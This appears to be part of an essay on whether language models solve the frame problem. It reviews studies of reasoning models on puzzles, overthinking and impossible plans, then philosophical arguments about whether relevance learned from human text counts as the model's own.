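*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, argued that the improvement had a hard limit. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. Each move changes the position of one disc and leaves the rest where they were, so a long solution is a demanding test of whether a model can keep track of what stays the same.

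On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models often did as well as reasoning models or better, using far fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds solved almost none of the hardest puzzles, and as the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less. Giving them the algorithm made no real difference. They then only had to carry out the steps, so the failure was apparently not just a failure to find a plan.

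*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that even a tiny error rate per token can make a mistake likely in a long solution. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. At 99.99 per cent accuracy per token, the chance of a perfect 10,000-token answer is less than 37 per cent. The comment also argued that some models had stopped because of limits on output length, and that they could instead write a short program that printed the whole solution.

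This is a fair objection to the claim that the models don't understand the puzzle. It is a weaker defence of their state tracking. A system that has to follow a thousand changes needs a very low error rate, however well it understands the puzzle, and when a model writes a program instead, the computer running it does the tracking.

The comment's other objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs made up of an actor and an agent cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but *The Illusion of Thinking* included larger groups and marked every answer for those groups wrong. Shojaee and colleagues replied that this didn't affect their main finding, because most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

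The length of the answer can't explain that failure. If each move took ten tokens, even a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy per token would write the whole solution correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed at this puzzle, which has a shorter solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the Tower of Hanoi appears far more often in training text, which would be evidence that the models have only masked the frame problem.

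*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. Models still struggled at around eight discs when they could give their moves in instalments, so the limit on output did not fully explain their failures. On River Crossing, they solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. Groups that large need a boat for at least four, so two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Three pairs with a boat for two are much harder because no such routine works.

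The results on long solutions are also out of date. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools, longer than the shortest solution for ten discs. Some plans repeat simple patterns, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 could keep track of 1,729 arbitrary changes. But any length at which written reasoning must fail is well beyond the point where the models of early 2025 failed.

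### When to stop thinking

A reasoning model can keep writing until it reaches a limit set by its developer, so training has to teach it when to stop. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues studied how well this works on easy questions. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of two and three, it worked out the answer 13 times in about 900 tokens. On mathematics problems, the first solution was usually correct, and the later ones added little.

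Reasoning models have more trouble with questions that have no answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues removed a necessary fact from mathematical questions, so the right response was to point out that something was missing. Reasoning models produced much longer responses to these questions than to the complete ones, while ordinary models were more likely to identify the gap in a short response. The reasoning models' output often suggested early that a premise was missing, but they kept trying to find an answer.

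o1-preview had a similar weakness in planning. Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could reach the goal. It correctly called 27 per cent of them impossible and offered a full plan for 54 per cent, although it had solved nearly all the ordinary problems. A likely reason is that developers train these models mainly on problems with answers, so giving up rarely earns a reward.

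Dennett's robots R1D1 and R2D1 were lost among irrelevant consequences. A model that adds two and three 13 times has a different problem, because it has the right answer from the beginning but is poor at detecting that nothing further could change it. This is closer to Fodor's worry about when to stop thinking than to the problem of side effects. The missing-premise cases are closer to Dennett's fable, because the model identifies the one fact that should end the search but keeps searching.

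Unlike the robots, the models normally stop, and on many tasks they stop at a sensible point. Gemini, for example, used a steady 47 tokens per step. But their effort doesn't always match what a problem needs. They wrote less on the hardest puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that more complex drawing tasks didn't always lead to longer chains of reasoning. Training seems to have taught the models when to stop on some kinds of problem, but not how to judge in general whether more thought would help.

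### Relevance learned from success

Reasoning training also changes the argument about masking. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote, so it favours the considerations people usually mention. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers, so it strengthens the model's tendency to use any consideration that leads to them, even one that hardly anybody has ever written down.

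Suppose such a consideration appears in 2 per cent of a model's attempts at some kind of problem, and the model succeeds in 90 per cent of those attempts and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 100 attempts, on average 1.8 would succeed with the consideration and 9.8 without it, so it would appear in about 16 per cent of the successes. If the model learned to imitate its successful attempts exactly, the consideration would appear in 16 per cent of its attempts in the next round and 62 per cent in the one after. In this calculation, how often people mention the consideration affects only the starting figure.

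DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes close to a pure case of reasoning training. DeepSeek took a model pretrained on ordinary text and trained it further by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of how to reason through a problem. DeepSeek reports that the model's score on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. ARC Prize saw R1-Zero as a prototype for training with "zero human bottlenecks", in which a model could produce its own training data.

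The starting figure matters, though, because if the model's attempts never include the consideration, training has no success containing it to strengthen. Reinforcement learning selects from what the model already tries, and a language model's first attempts come from human text. This is consistent with the finding that ordinary Qwen could already adapt to QwQ's new meanings. Still, evolution also selects from variations it doesn't design, and we don't credit its results to the original organisms. After enough rounds of training, what the model treats as relevant in a type of problem could depend much more on what worked than on what people wrote.

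A more serious limitation is that reasoning training requires a way to check answers. A program can check a plan for moving blocks, but it can't check whether advice about breakfast should have mentioned deforestation in Borneo. For such questions, developers usually rely on human ratings, or on a model trained to predict them. The reward then favours whatever the raters thought relevant, so the model again borrows human judgments of relevance, this time through the ratings. It is especially hard to reward a model for finding a connection that people overlook, because raters who haven't thought of the connection won't notice when an answer omits it.

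Skills learned on checkable problems could still carry over to the rest. ARC Prize doubted in early 2025 that reinforcement learning alone could achieve this, because the method had not yet produced a broad shared vocabulary like the one that lets people use a word from one field in another. There are also signs that a habit rewarded in one field can unhelpfully shape what a model attends to in another. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 kept turning to mathematics when drawing pictures with typed characters, even where a more intuitive approach would have been much more efficient.

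The evidence from everyday questions is mixed. Reasoning models have made mistakes on questions about undersized kiwis and the trip to the car wash, and in 2026 GPT-5.5 avoided fewer than half of SaliTrap's impossible plans. But the best models came close to human raters in spotting unstated requirements on CORE-100, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though success in those games is also checkable because they have a definite goal. None of this work compared a model with the same model before reasoning training, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for blocks. To find out whether rewards for correct answers also teach a model to use seemingly unrelated knowledge in everyday situations, researchers would have to run that comparison on questions where the prompt omits the relevant fact and no program can mark the answer.

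## Whether relevance learned from human text is the model's own

Suppose a model does mention deforestation in Borneo when someone asks about breakfast, and makes equally good connections in a hundred other unfamiliar cases. A critic could still object that the model got its sense of what matters from people. A higher test score wouldn't answer this objection, which is about where the ability came from.

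### Origin and reach

A trainee electrician learns from her teacher to switch off the mains before touching a wire. In a house with solar panels, some wires may stay live even then. If she thinks of the panels without having been warned about them, her sense of what matters goes beyond the lesson, and beyond that of another trainee who learned from the same teacher but only ever switches off the mains.

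Even if a model's judgements of relevance are borrowed from human text, it doesn't follow that the frame problem is only masked. That claim is about how widely the judgements apply, so it needs evidence that they don't extend beyond the cases they were learned from.

If a competence were fake merely because it was learned from others, most human competence would be fake too. People learn from parents, teachers and books that a hob stays hot after someone turns it off, and that a contract needs a signature. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) deny that language models are intelligent agents, yet they describe learning from other people's experience as arguably the secret of human evolutionary success.

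Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* about the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce statistical patterns from their training text. Human thinking also depends heavily on learning patterns, so the argument could also rule out human understanding. They think the test is whether training gives a system more sophisticated abilities.

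What a network learns from a set of examples can come to reach much further without any change in the examples. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. At first it answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After many more passes through the same training questions, it had learned a general method, which places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles, and it did well on new questions too.

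Everyday relevance probably doesn't follow a single rule as clock arithmetic does. A closer case is Patel and Pavlick's 2022 test of GPT-3, which had learned about directions only from text. They showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1 and labelled a few examples as lying to the north or east. GPT-3 could then also recognise south and west. When they rotated the grids so that the usual words no longer fitted, it still learned quickly from examples. Its knowledge of how directions relate to one another therefore wasn't tied to their usual layout.

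### Correcting what one inherits

The strongest reply accepts that people inherit most of their judgements but points out that they can revise them when they see the results. A gardener whose father taught her to water every plant daily can notice that her cactus is rotting and water it less, because she wants it to live. According to this reply, a language model only passes on advice like the father's.

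Farrell and colleagues provide the first half of this reply, arguing that people and other animals act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Imitation would be pointless if nobody did this, since somebody had to discover that cactuses rot before anyone could write a warning in a book. Jaeger and colleagues provide the other half in their argument about living things, which is that relevance requires having something at stake.

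Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model revises its views within a conversation, even though its weights stay fixed while people use it, because it adapts to examples and corrections in its context window. They are answering an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that one has a belief only if one ought to change it given strong evidence against it, and that one is obliged to do only what one can do. It would follow that a system that can't revise its views has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could have short-lived beliefs while it processes a text, even if what its weights store is too rigid to count as belief.

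This answers Helton's argument well, but it only partly answers the case of the gardener. A model that learns about the rotting cactus from one user will give the next user the same bad advice. Goldstein and Levinstein note that people forget things too, but they don't lose everything they have learned at the end of each conversation. Notes can carry a correction forward if the model later recognises when a note applies. Developers can also train the next version on the mistake, but then it is the developers who decide which mistakes deserve correcting.

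Self-correction matters even more on some theories of representation. Millière and Buckner mention Buckner's proposal that an internal state represents whatever the system's error-correction would make it indicate better over time. If so, it would be unclear what the states of a system that never corrected itself represented. Most theories of this type instead define what a state represents by what evolution or training selected it for, which is an easier condition for a model with fixed weights to meet.

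On whether a system has anything at stake, Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's distinction between being an agent and having desires. A system is an agent if it can learn which of its outputs help to achieve a goal. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Many systems built on language models are arguably agents, but most lack desires in this sense because their designers give them their goals.

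"The model's own" can therefore refer to the goal or to the ability to tell what bears on it. The frame problem is about the ability, which can serve someone else's goal, as when the pharmacist checks a customer's medicines. A critic may reply that the pharmacist would never have acquired her skill without goals of her own. That is probably true of pharmacists, but it is again a claim about the skill's origin.

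### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat large models as agents. They compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises much about production that buyers don't need to know. A language model summarises a vast body of text and can also reorganise it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

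The judgements of relevance then belong to all these people. A library catalogue may lead a reader to the right shelf, but librarians judged which books belonged there. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that builds on this work, calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Farrell and colleagues also predict that models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. *AI as Social Technology* explains this as a trade-off of training for good average performance. If 99 per cent of situations are common, a change that raises accuracy by one percentage point in those and lowers it by 50 points in the rest still raises the average by about half a point. The model may also give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar.

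GPT-4's trouble with base nine fits this prediction well. But a trade-off arises only if doing better in common situations makes a model worse in rare ones. A general method of addition works for both familiar and unfamiliar sums, so a model that learns it can improve at the first without getting worse at the second. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games also counts against the prediction. The account is a better fit for a model that answers from its training text than for one that tries things out and changes its approach when they fail. Farrell and colleagues allow that an artificial system could one day do what intelligent agents do, but in March 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from it.

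They also suggest that large models could find patterns that no individual can see and new connections between fields. This is close to what Fodor meant by isotropy. The material for such a connection would come from human writing, but no writer would have judged its parts relevant to each other. This fits the comparison with markets, since a price can also reflect more than any buyer or seller knows. So even if a model is a cultural technology, it doesn't follow that it merely masks the frame problem.

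### Representations and perhaps beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. They draw five conditions from philosophical theories of representation: the states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. Besides Othello-GPT, they cite Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes can read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2's internal vectors. The layout of these vectors closely matches real geography and chronology.

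They are much less certain that models have beliefs and desires. They consider instability the most serious difficulty, because a small change in a prompt can greatly alter a model's behaviour. They reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different answers. The second suggestion needs independent evidence, since a flexible enough goal would fit almost any answer. Measuring beliefs directly is also difficult. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so the probes were probably detecting something other than truth.

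If Goldstein and Levinstein are right about representations, a model has more than a store of other people's phrases. But a representation of a fact is useless if the model doesn't use it when the fact matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, recommended walking to a car wash despite its knowledge that the car has to be there.

Millière and Buckner's survey describes a similar dispute about language. Lederman and Mahowald proposed in 2024 that a model's words get their meaning from the human text it trained on, much as a library book's words get theirs from its author. They also raise a problem for this view. A model can apparently introduce a new name, such as one for part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters, even though no earlier writer used that name for that thing. They respond that if a model's behaviour is best explained by intentions, it may have the intentions needed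 to introduce a name.

New judgements of relevance raise the same difficulty for the view that all relevance is borrowed. Astra recorded which control operated which part of a machine in an unfamiliar game, though no author had singled out that fact as relevant. Astra arguably learned its general habit of noting controls from people, but so did most children who play the game.

### Whether people solve the frame problem

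The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how to explain people's "apparent ability" to base decisions only on relevant facts. "Apparent" is the right word, because people often overlook things that matter. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, distinguishes six forms of the problem and argues that people solve some but not others.

Two of Chow's forms of the frame problem together make up what this report calls the relevance version. One is how to limit what one considers to a manageable amount, and the other is how to make sure that what one considers is mostly what matters. Chow illustrates the difficulty with the task of working out whether there is beer in a friend's fridge. Tonight's football result has no obvious bearing on that, but it becomes relevant if the friend drinks too much whenever his team wins.

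Samuels and other philosophers have suggested that people cope by using heuristics, fallible shortcuts with rules about where to look and when to stop. Someone who has lost her keys might check her coat and the kitchen table and then give up. This keeps the search short, but she finds the keys only if they are in one of those places. Chow objects that such heuristics solve only the first problem, since a short search can still turn up the wrong things. He concludes that people avoid the trouble the second problem threatens to cause without solving it, because their minds are organised in a way that guides them towards relevant information. On his account, this organisation solves a different part of the frame problem.

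A trained network is organised too, in that "margarine" makes "palm oil" more likely. If Chow is right about people, language models may be in a similar position, with no guarantee of finding what matters but an organisation that often leads them to it. How well that organisation works is an empirical question. The human raters on CORE-100 met nearly all the unstated requirements, so people's lack of a general solution is no defence of a model that meets half of them.

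No person has ever considered every relevant fact, which counts against demanding that a model do so. Chow points out that the number of hairs on Caesar's head on the day he died could in principle be relevant to an economic forecast, yet nobody can know it. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor's case against computational theories of the mind relies on a standard of rationality that nothing could meet, and that we should replace it with one that a thinker could meet, at least in principle.

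### Which mistakes to excuse

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A pianist who plays badly in gloves hasn't lost her ability to play. Success can mislead as well, since a student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without understanding the subject. Millière and Buckner apply both halves of the distinction to language models, whose failures may come from some demand unrelated to the ability in question. (They cite Millière and Rathkopf for a broader defence of the view that performance and competence can come apart in both directions.)

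Defenders of the models often reply to examples of bad reasoning by pointing out that people make similar mistakes, and there is good evidence for this. Many people accept invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe, such as "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." They also find it easier to check whether a rule holds when it is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models, and that the models were less confident about problems that people took longer to solve.

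But a mistake's resemblance to human error is a poor reason to excuse it. A model trained on human writing may have copied the mistake, so the resemblance could even be a sign of borrowing. Excusing only the mistakes that people also make is also unfair to models, because their limitations differ from ours. People forget the beginning of a long story, which a model can usually still attend to. A model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives the word as one or two tokens. That mistake would be odd in a person, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can identify what is relevant.

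A better test removes the suspected obstacle without giving away the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and this is evidence of competence because the change didn't reveal the answer. When Opper changed "drive" to "take my car", the new wording revealed what the models had overlooked, so their success is mostly evidence that the hint worked.

Some cases are harder to classify. Millière and Buckner mention evidence that language models can develop a general mechanism for judging whether an argument is valid, but that conflicting knowledge elsewhere in the model sometimes overrides it. In a test of logic, one might count the model as competent but subject to interference. For the frame problem, letting a familiar association override what matters in the present case is itself a failure, whether a person or a model does it.

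A fair comparison would therefore give people and models the same information, enough time, and the same opportunity to keep and reread notes. It would require reasonable success in unfamiliar situations, not the identification of every relevant fact, and would judge errors by how often they occur and what removes them, not by how human they look. It should also test whether each can correct an inherited judgement, since the ability to do so is the strongest reason for calling a person's judgement her own.

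For example, nearly everyone learns that red taps run hot and blue taps run cold. Suppose the colours are reversed in one building, and the participants, human and artificial, discover this when a blue tap scalds somebody. Later, among many other jobs, they have to run a cool bath for a child, and nobody mentions the accident. They should choose the red tap, but they shouldn't change their minds about red fire extinguishers. A model that chooses the blue tap while the note about the scalding is still in its context window has failed to treat it as relevant, whereas a model that has lost its notes may only have a memory problem.
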